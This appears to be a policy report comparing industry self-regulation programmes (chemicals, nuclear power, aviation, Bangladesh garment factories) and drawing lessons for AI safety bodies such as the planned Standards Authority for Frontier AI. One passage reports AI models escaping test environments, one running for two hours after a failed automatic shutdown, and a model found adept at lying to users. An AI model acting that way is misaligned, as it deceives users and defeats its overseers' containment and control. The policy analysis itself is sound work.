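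Researchers could test certification by comparing how members and outsiders changed after 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. The 2014 draft of the accident study had cited early evidence that certification reduced pollution, but the finished pollution study did not support this.

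One explanation is that the certifiers checked management practices. An auditor can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction plan, trained staff and regular reviews even if it emits as much as before. Another is that there was little left to gain on safety. Li and colleagues found no significant safety advantage for members in the years after 1995, possibly because the rest of the industry had caught up.

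The accident result does not rule out a modest benefit. If serious accidents were as common as in the earlier study, the 10,315 yearly plant records in the 2018 study would contain only about 130 of them, too few to detect a small change. Li and colleagues also cite two studies in which certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, coincided with improved environmental performance at plants.

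In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King is more positive. He writes that effective programmes tend to have impartial evaluation and an outside threat, and often use third-party checks. He also says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That research may well have helped bring about certification, but the two later studies give little reason to think certification delivered what he and Lenox had hoped.

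### The 33/50 programme

The EPA launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. In the announcement, the agency's head called the programme "a promising experiment" in whether voluntary goals could work alongside regulation.

The country met both targets. According to the agency's final report (EPA, 1999), releases had fallen 40% by 1992 and reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. About 1,300 companies joined, 13% of those eligible, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Their releases fell 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for other companies.

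The 1988 baseline makes the programme look more effective than it was, because companies got credit for cuts they had made before it existed. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by the US Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the reductions up to that point had come before the programme began. The US was also already phasing out some of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer.

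The totals in the EPA report allow a fairer comparison, which separates the two years before the programme from the five that followed:

| Period | Average yearly cut, members | Average yearly cut, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 1990–1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

Members were already cutting three times as fast as other companies before they were invited to join. Afterwards both groups sped up, members by 3.8 percentage points and the others by 4.9. On this evidence, joining made no difference. But two years is a short baseline, and members may have had fewer low-cost cuts left to make. The programme could also have influenced companies that never joined, since the EPA wrote to thousands of them.

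The programme looks more effective when the 17 chemicals it targeted are compared with other reported chemicals. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47%, while releases of the others fell by 25%. Releases of both groups had fallen at almost the same rate from 1988 to 1990. The treaty explains part of this difference but probably not all of it, because releases of the targeted chemicals that don't harm the ozone layer still fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, compared with about 36% for the chemicals outside the programme.

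Economists have disagreed about how much the programme reduced companies' releases. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the prospects of public recognition and lower legal costs gave chemical companies strong reasons to join. After they adjusted for which firms joined, members had still cut their releases by more than non-members.

In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2011; not Madhu Khanna, who wrote the 1999 study) reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. Some of the plants had made their own commitments to the EPA and others had not. Releases fell at both kinds of plant, and the plants that had committed did no better once the researchers allowed for other differences.

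These studies measure different things, so both could be right. Suppose a company joins 33/50 for the good publicity and orders all ten of its plants to cut their releases by half. Three of the plants also sign up with the EPA. Comparing companies would suggest that the programme worked, because this one did better than its rivals, but comparing the three plants with the other seven would show no difference. Vidovic and Khanna designed their study to test what happens when a plant gets no reward of its own for taking part. Their result is good evidence that an unrewarded promise changes little, but weaker evidence against rewarding companies. However, their earlier study of companies had not found the programme effective either.

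*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) later supported the more favourable view, so the dispute remains open. The National Academies blame part of the problem on the EPA, whose evaluation could not separate the programme's effect from other causes.

### Free-riding inside a programme

A company can free-ride by joining a voluntary programme and then missing its pledge, as well as by staying out. The 33/50 programme imposed no penalty for missing a goal or dropping out. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure, 186 missed them. Those 186 had pledged to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, and their releases were slightly higher in 1995 than in 1990. The other companies cut far more than they had pledged, so the 779 together still beat their combined pledge by more than a third, and the total did not reveal that some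 had fallen short.

Free-riding can also happen within a company. The EPA recognised the parent company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so every other plant shared the credit. The same could happen in AI if a developer has only its chatbot audited and then advertises itself as an audited company. This is another reason to make members publish the scope of their audits.

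### Automatic emergency braking

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. The system detects a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The promise was easy to check because buyers can see from a car's specifications whether the system is standard, and yearly public counts for each carmaker showed which ones were slow. By contrast, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a chemical company had adopted the hundred or so practices in Responsible Care.

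The pledge also committed carmakers to something that customers might pay for. The car's buyer gets much of the benefit, whereas people who live near a chemical plant usually aren't its customers. And the US regulator had the power to require the brakes, as it later did.

The pledge's effect is harder to establish. So many carmakers signed that few were left to compare them with, and they might have fitted the brakes anyway as the technology became cheaper. Estimates of how much faster the pledge worked than a regulation don't settle this. Suppose the pledge took six years, a regulation would have taken nine, and ordinary competition would have taken seven. The pledge would then have been three years faster than the regulation but only one year faster than doing nothing. The yearly counts also show only whether a car has the system, and some systems stop a car better than others.

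### Which features matter?

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | 33/50 | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Adopt management practices | Cut releases, mostly by an amount the company chose | Make one device standard |
| What outsiders could see | Each plant's releases, but few of its practices | Each plant's releases | Each carmaker's progress |
| Threat of regulation | General pressure on the industry | Weak | A rule requiring the device |
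| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion, in theory | None | A poor showing in the yearly counts |
| Effect | None found on pollution, probably fewer accidents | Disputed | Hard to estimate without a comparison group |

Making a practice observable seems to help only if the company has promised a result that people can check. Anyone could look up the toxic releases of a Responsible Care member, but the company had never promised a particular level, so nobody could use the figures to show that it had broken a promise. In 33/50, most companies did promise an amount, and the public data later showed how many had missed it. A phased programme needs both a stated result and figures for each company.

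The threat of regulation was probably too weak in the EPA's 33/50 programme. The agency said that a company would "receive no special scrutiny if it elects not to participate" (Innes and Sam, 2008). Companies still had reasons to worry about the law, and Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies which found that plants with more inspections or penalties under air-pollution law were more likely to join. These studies show that legal pressure can bring in members, but not that it makes them do more once they have joined. King and Lenox find better evidence that a threat works in the nuclear industry, where a federal regulator backed the operators' peer reviews.

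They also argue that a programme needs penalties administered by informed outsiders. Trade associations find it difficult to impose penalties, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other. Responsible Care shows what happens without penalties, but not that certification solves the problem. The association added certification sixteen years after the launch, and nobody has found a clear improvement.

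The accident and pollution studies suggest that another factor is whether a practice saves money for the company adopting it. The programme seems to have worked better for the goal that saved companies money. This comparison is unusually informative because the programme, its rules and most of its members were the same in both studies, and only the goal differed.

The other inferences are weaker. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and three programmes can cover at most three of those combinations. The braking pledge had an observable practice, public progress reports and a credible threat of regulation, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered or whether all were necessary. The industries also differ in ways unrelated to how the programmes worked. A chemical plant may need years and a lot of money to change its process, while a carmaker can buy a braking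 system from a supplier.

### What this means for AI practices

As with the braking system, anyone can check whether a company has a published safety framework. This probably helps explain why AI companies have kept their promises to publish frameworks better than most of their other promises. But checking that a framework exists does not measure how well it works, just as the yearly counts did not measure how well the brakes worked.

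Internal monitoring is more like the Responsible Care codes. Two developers could both report that a team monitors their AI agents, even if one team reviews every serious alert within an hour and the other has a backlog of several weeks. An auditor who checked only for a policy, a team and a schedule of meetings would pass both.

Programme designers could make the quality of a company's monitoring visible by measuring its results. For example, an auditor could have agents commit 100 harmless rule violations, without warning the monitoring team, and record how many the team catches within a day. The company could publish that figure, allowing comparison with other companies, without revealing how its monitoring works. However, planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, and a company could tune its monitoring to the test, so the auditor would need to keep changing the violations.

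Some practices will need less outside pressure than others. A voluntary programme might be enough to spread monitoring that stops an agent from deleting a company's own data, because such monitoring saves the company money, much as preventing an explosion does. Holding back a profitable model mainly protects other people. Judging by the chemical industry's record, a voluntary programme without penalties would probably do little to persuade companies to do it.

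Researchers who evaluate AI programmes should also expect selection bias in the opposite direction from Responsible Care, which looked worse than it was because it attracted dirtier companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first AI companies to sign the White House pledges were already closer to meeting them. If so, a simple comparison would make an AI programme look better than it is.

A better comparison would need incident figures from non-members as well as members, but a voluntary programme cannot require non-members to supply them. The chemical studies were possible only because the law required every large plant to report, and King and Lenox warn that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

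## What must a coordinating body do?

A coordinating body for AI safety has to set requirements, collect evidence, protect confidential reports, decide who is qualified to audit, and compare members with one another. It also has to escalate failures to someone with more power over the company, such as its board, its insurer or a regulator. It has to do more than the chemical industry's trade association, which wrote detailed codes for its members but for years did little to check or enforce them.

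### Independence and trust

A coordinating body needs to be independent of its members when it sets requirements, qualifies auditors and escalates failures. Companies that control the body can choose requirements they already meet and approve lenient auditors. A body that gets most of its budget from three companies may hesitate to report one of them.

Confidential reporting depends on trust, because companies withhold information when they fear being sued or losing a competitive advantage. To compare its members, the coordinating body needs them to supply honest data and trust that it judges their rivals by the same standard.

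These needs conflict when one organisation does everything. If a body that had only circulated lessons from near misses began to fine companies for what they report, they might report far fewer. US aviation has separated collecting reports from enforcement since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

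Australia has not yet decided how to protect AI companies that report incidents. In November 2026 its government announced plans to require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement does not limit how officials could use what a company discloses. A government review published the same day as the announcement recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.

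### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their position. An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a careful operator had reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

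INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know what good work looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team reads procedures, watches people work and examines equipment, so it can notice when a good policy has little effect in the control room. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the findings with the company's chief executive.

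The ratings are not public, but Rees describes a yearly meeting where INPO showed them, plant by plant, to the assembled chief executives. This embarrassed the head of a badly run company in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating could also cost a company money. The operators own the insurer, so they share the cost of each other's accidents.

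Peer pressure from INPO did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the leaders of the company that ran the plant, and the company's chief executive soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, since a company that ignored its peers risked the attention of an agency that could close its plant.

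Critics have objected to INPO's secrecy. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. The ruling protects frank reporting but leaves outsiders unable to check the ratings. Inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited the plant without discovering the damage.

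US plants became more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can measure how much. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its rules after the same accident.

Peer inspection would be harder in AI. Most US electricity companies served separate regions when INPO began, so an inspector's employer gained little from seeing another plant. AI developers compete for the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a limited form of peer inspection, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would probe the other's commercially available models for weaknesses and promise not to keep the other's data. This could reveal faults in a product, but it wouldn't show how a company isolates its test environments, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Elon Musk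 has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release, which could catch faults earlier but would show rivals more about unreleased products.

### Aviation's ten-year target

In 1997 a White House commission proposed cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue the target. CAST looks for the measures that would prevent the most deaths and tracks whether the industry adopts them. Unlike INPO, it does not inspect or rate companies.

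CAST's analysts first grouped past accidents by type, such as "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. For each type they listed what had gone wrong, then scored possible remedies by how likely each was to have prevented the accidents and how practical it was. CAST adopted the most promising as "safety enhancements", gave each a plan and a responsible organisation, and tracked progress.

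A coordinating body for AI could use the same method. Suppose it studies 50 past incidents and finds that better isolation of test environments would have prevented 16, automatic alerts 15, and stricter limits on agents' permissions 10. If isolation would also have prevented 9 of the 15 incidents that alerts would have, adding alerts to isolation prevents only 6 more. If isolation would have prevented none of the 10 that permission limits would have, the body should introduce the limits before alerts.

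CAST reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% over roughly the target period. It can't take credit for the whole fall, since the FAA itself also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. The causes are hard to separate. For example, terrain-warning systems were on CAST's list, but some airlines had started installing them earlier, and an FAA rule issued in 2000 made them compulsory from 2005.

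The commission proposed its target just after 1996, an unusually deadly year, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. US airlines have so few fatal accidents that one crash can greatly change a year's figures. Accident rates also fell in many other countries. CAST is therefore good evidence that competitors and their regulator can agree on a list of measures and carry it out, but weaker evidence of how many deaths the list prevented.

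### The bodies that AI already has

The Frontier Model Forum does some of this work for AI. Its *Our mission* lists three aims: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing independent safety research, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its initial research budget was modest. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*.

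None of the Forum's three aims involves inspecting, rating or penalising members. Its one possible source of leverage is its membership conditions. According to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*, membership at launch was open to companies that showed a strong commitment to safety and took part in joint projects. The Forum could use conditions like these to exclude a careless company, but this would give it leverage only if companies valued membership enough to change their behaviour.

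Government AI safety institutes are more independent of developers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to help write international standards because they have technical staff, a government mandate and the ability to bring national experts together. The institutes also test models. Their main weakness as coordinating bodies is that most cannot compel a company to do anything.

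The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has three years of experience in testing frontier models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements. AISI's access to models depends on consent. According to Fladgate, Anthropic decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. The US government may have influenced the decision, since it had blocked American developers from giving AISI early access. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the US government lifted the block on 11 October.

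The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might speed up decisions, but it would bring the testers closer to politicians with strong views about AI.

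### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the industry if necessary. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

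Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li Jia's (李佳) Chinese-language account of The Information's story.

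According to Li Jia, SAFA plans to support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Specifying how to carry out the commitments is the most unusual of these tasks, because the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

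The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already did some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add further tests. Two testers could catch more problems than one, but they could also duplicate each other's work or let a developer advertise whichever result it preferred. An agreement to publish any conflicting results for the same model would reduce this selective advertising.

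Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The difficulty is that the founding companies would be writing rules that might later bind competitors who had no part in drafting them.

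The people under discussion to lead SAFA included former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations, though the group had not yet approached all of them. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but SAFA would need rules to keep Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI and Barnes out of deciding whether METR qualifies as an auditor.

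As of early December 2026, SAFA is best described as a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have confirmed it. CNA's report on the White House meeting of 3 December, which all three companies attended, gives dates for auditors and internal controls but does not mention SAFA.

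The table compares the planned body with the other three:

| Task | INPO | CAST | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | Standards for running a plant | Agreed list of safety measures | Identifies best practices | Standards for testing and incident reports |
| Collect evidence | Inspects plants | Analyses accidents and tracks adoption | Members share information | Supports outside testing, may also test |
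| Protect reports | Keeps them confidential | Relies partly on confidential safety data | Confidential sharing among members | Not set out |
| Qualify auditors | Assembles its own teams | No role | No stated role | Accredits auditors |
| Compare members | Ratings shown to chief executives | Does not rank companies | No stated role | Not set out |
| Escalate failures | Chief executive, board, insurer, regulator | The FAA, a member, can write rules | No stated procedure | Powers not set out |

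SAFA would add the accreditation of auditors, which the Forum lacks. The biggest gaps are in the last two rows, where INPO was strongest.

### Common standards or each company's own responsibility?

Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman favour common standards. In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies and having the companies coordinate on safety standards. The argument for coordination comes from the race models, in which a company that is careful alone falls behind.

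Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes new AI regulations but thinks a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut down. He said at a September meeting hosted by King Charles that each company is responsible for deploying its models safely, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). One advantage of clear responsibility is that a company can't blame a committee for its own decision.

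The events of that month gave each side some support. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model was good at lying to users, and no coordinating body had to intervene. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. In another case, an automatic shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. A company's own incentives can evidently lead it to withhold a product with an obvious fault, but they had not been enough to make companies isolate dangerous tests reliably.

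Some critics want coordination but don't trust the companies to run it. Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October for an international body that would set containment standards, keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make that registry public. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, and Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is insufficient for AI. Li Jia cites a person involved in the Forum's work who warned that companies and politicians sometimes respond to concerns about a risk by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

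Smaller competitors object for a different reason. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. Cohere would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a standard that requires a million-dollar audit of every model would barely affect Google and could put a small developer out of business.

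### Which safety cooperation could break competition law?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, restricts agreements among rivals that reduce competition. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to permit certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one to let the three companies talk about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that several experts pointed to an earlier statement by US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

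The two companies' positions are easier to reconcile once talking about safety is distinguished from agreeing to slow down. The risk depends largely on what companies agree to do:

| Cooperation | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of a security flaw | Low | Helps each company repair its product and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Publishing a common test or report format | Low | Any company can use it and still decide when to release |
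| Accrediting auditors | Moderate | Unfair criteria could shut out auditors or raise smaller rivals' costs |
| Exchanging planned release dates | High | Rivals could adjust their own plans |
| Agreeing to delay new models | High | Customers lose the benefit of competition for that period |

These ratings are only a rough guide, because courts look at the details. A good motive does not guarantee that a court will allow a restriction on competition. In the 1970s, a US engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites the ruling to argue against letting officials restrict competition for the sake of safety.

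Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. His concern applies most strongly to a body that both writes the rules and decides which rivals must follow them.

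Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed an exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One useful form is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. SAFA's founders could request one before the launch. They could also reduce the risk of a challenge by letting smaller developers help draft standards and by not discussing release plans in meetings. An agreement to pause would remain the hardest case, and a letter about test methods wouldn't cover it.

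### How close is the comparison with FINRA?

Like FINRA, SAFA would be a private body that writes and applies rules for the industry that funds it. Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry so that SAFA can afford skilled staff and the computing power for large tests.

FINRA's authority, however, comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the US public to join, and FINRA can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. If FINRA wrote a rule that favoured large brokers, the SEC could reject it.

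SAFA would have none of this under the reported plan. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and keep selling its models. A smaller company that thought a standard was unfair would have no agency to appeal to and would probably have to sue. Government oversight can also protect against antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges' fixed commissions were immune from such suits because the SEC supervised them. Without a comparable supervisor, an agreement among AI developers to delay their models would have less protection.

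Oversight by an agency gives outsiders somewhere to complain and gives the private body a reason to act before the agency does. It doesn't guarantee good supervision, however. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008.

CAISSI is a possible supervisor for SAFA because it already has technical staff, but it evaluates models and does not regulate companies, so Congress would probably have to give it new powers. Under Australia's plan, a new regulator would enforce the rules and the national safety institute would supply expertise. The institute could then keep a cooperative relationship with developers, because the regulator would impose the penalties.

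Until a government provides such support, SAFA's founders could copy the parts of INPO that rest on private agreements. They could let outside inspectors into their test facilities, show the ratings to every member's chief executive and board, and ask insurers to charge badly rated companies more. But a rich developer might pay the higher premium or leave SAFA, which would have no equivalent of the NRC's power to shut down a nuclear plant.

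## Who besides the companies should have a say?

A peer body like INPO, or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, leaves the companies to decide among themselves what is safe enough. Other people bear much of the risk and know things the companies don't, so there is a good case for including them. But including them achieves little if they can only give their views and have no power over the decisions.

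### Consultation, votes and enforcement

Suppose a programme is drafting a rule on reporting AI agents that act without permission, and a union of software workers wants the rule to cover agents that developers use internally. If the programme only consults the union, it can read the union's request and ignore it. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American city planning, puts consultation on the fourth of eight rungs. Arnstein classes it as a form of tokenism because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views.

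A vote gives the union more influence, but how much more depends on its share of the seats. With two of eleven seats, it has to persuade at least four other members to win, while half the seats would let it block any rule it considers too weak.

The right to enforce commitments matters after the vote. If a developer hides an incident, a union with this right can take the case to an arbitrator, who can order the company to report it. A group can hold this right without having a vote. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system could require incident reporting in its contract and sue if the developer doesn't report an incident, even if the hospital has no role in the programme.

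### What outsiders know

Researchers can test several companies' products in the same way and publish the results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

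This comparison suggests that publicity made a difference, although five companies are a small sample and the three may have tuned their systems to the test. The researchers had no seat on any board, but they had access to the products, which outsiders lack when a model is only used internally.

A developer's staff can see whether a manager skipped a test or shortened it to meet a release date. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to raise such concerns without retaliation. Contractors who label training data know about other harms, such as the effect of reading violent material all day.

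Customers learn how a model fails in ordinary work, and a large customer can threaten to stop buying. People affected by a system may not be customers. For example, someone whose photograph a stranger has turned into a sexual image never agreed to the developer's terms and won't appear in its customer surveys, but knows how long it took to get the image removed.

None of these groups is neutral. Researchers may depend on a developer for funding or access, employees often own shares that could gain value from a faster release, and customers want low prices. A programme that includes only one of them would replace some of the companies' blind spots with others.

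### Do multi-stakeholder initiatives protect people?

Other industries have tried including outsiders for decades. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), the non-profit MSI Integrity drew on ten years of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments. These included the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, and the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. MSI Integrity compared the initiatives' rules and structures and used interviews, earlier studies and discussions with affected communities.

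Its conclusions were harsh:

- **Governance:** Only 13% of the initiatives included affected people in their governing bodies. Campaign groups often sat on boards in their place, but a campaigner in Geneva may have different priorities from a plantation worker.
- **Monitoring:** Methods were too weak to detect abuses reliably. Many initiatives relied on short audits or on companies' own reports.
- **Remedy:** Complaint procedures were seldom able to provide compensation or make a company repair the harm.

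MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives can be useful for discussion and learning, but that governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

Defenders of such initiatives answer that the initiatives vary too much to be judged together. In an earlier study of the Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative, Baumann-Pauly, Nolan and colleagues (2017) argue that initiatives focused on one industry are better able to set meaningful standards and hold members to them. Defenders also point out that without an imperfect initiative there may be no oversight at all, especially where governments are weak.

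Some measured results support them. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) compared Indonesian palm-oil plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, one of the 40 initiatives, with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation by an estimated third, from 9.8% to 6.6% a year. But the certified plantations had little forest left to protect, and certification had no detectable effect on fires or on the clearing of peatland forest.

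MSI Integrity mostly assessed how initiatives were designed. It found little evidence of benefits, but that doesn't prove there were none. The palm-oil study shows that an initiative can produce results despite design flaws. It doesn't address the criticism about remedy, because slower deforestation doesn't help a family that has already lost its land.

### Two factory-safety programmes in Bangladesh

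The collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people in April 2013. Within three months, clothing companies had set up two five-year programmes to make their suppliers' factories there safer. The two programmes covered the same hazards but gave workers' representatives very different powers.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
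| Companies | More than 200, many of them European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Who governed it | Equal numbers of company and union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside experts |
| Role of unions | Signed the agreement, voted and could enforce it | Could advise |
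| Action against a company that broke its promises | Binding arbitration | Discipline by the other members |
| Repairs completed, as each programme reported in 2018 | About 85% | 93% |

Both programmes sent engineers to look for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and required companies to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. By the autumn of 2014 the Accord had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, an average of roughly 70 per factory. It published the results for each factory, so workers and journalists could follow the repairs.

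Most factories missed their deadlines under the Accord. A 2016 report by four labour-rights groups, *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety in Bangladesh*, used Accord records to argue that many factories the Alliance described as "on track" were also well behind. The groups had helped bring about the Accord and signed it as witnesses, so they had a stake in how the two programmes compared. Neither programme had finished its repairs after five years. The Accord's companies and unions agreed to an extension, while the Alliance closed at the end of 2018.

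The company-led Alliance had a higher reported repair rate than the Accord, but the comparison is unreliable, partly because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories and partly because both programmes cut off suppliers that failed to cooperate. Cutting off suppliers can raise the repair rate without any new repairs. Suppose 100 factories have 100 hazards each and have fixed 8,500 of the 10,000. If a programme drops ten factories that fixed only 300 of their 1,000 hazards, the others have fixed 8,200 of 9,000, and the repair rate rises from 85% to 91%.

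The unions used their power to enforce the Accord. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two clothing companies at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, claiming that they had neither made their suppliers carry out repairs on time nor helped to make the repairs affordable. Both companies settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to fix hazards at more than 150 factories. The Alliance gave unions no comparable way to make a company pay.

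No study isolates the effect of union seats or arbitration, but a randomised trial tests a smaller form of worker participation. Laura Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance's member companies, which pressed a randomly chosen group of factories, out of 84, to set up the joint worker-manager safety committees that Bangladeshi law required. Compliance with the law increased and objective measures of safety improved slightly, with no detectable loss of wages, jobs or productivity. Badly managed factories didn't improve and their workers became less satisfied, so the committees helped most where managers could act on what workers told them.

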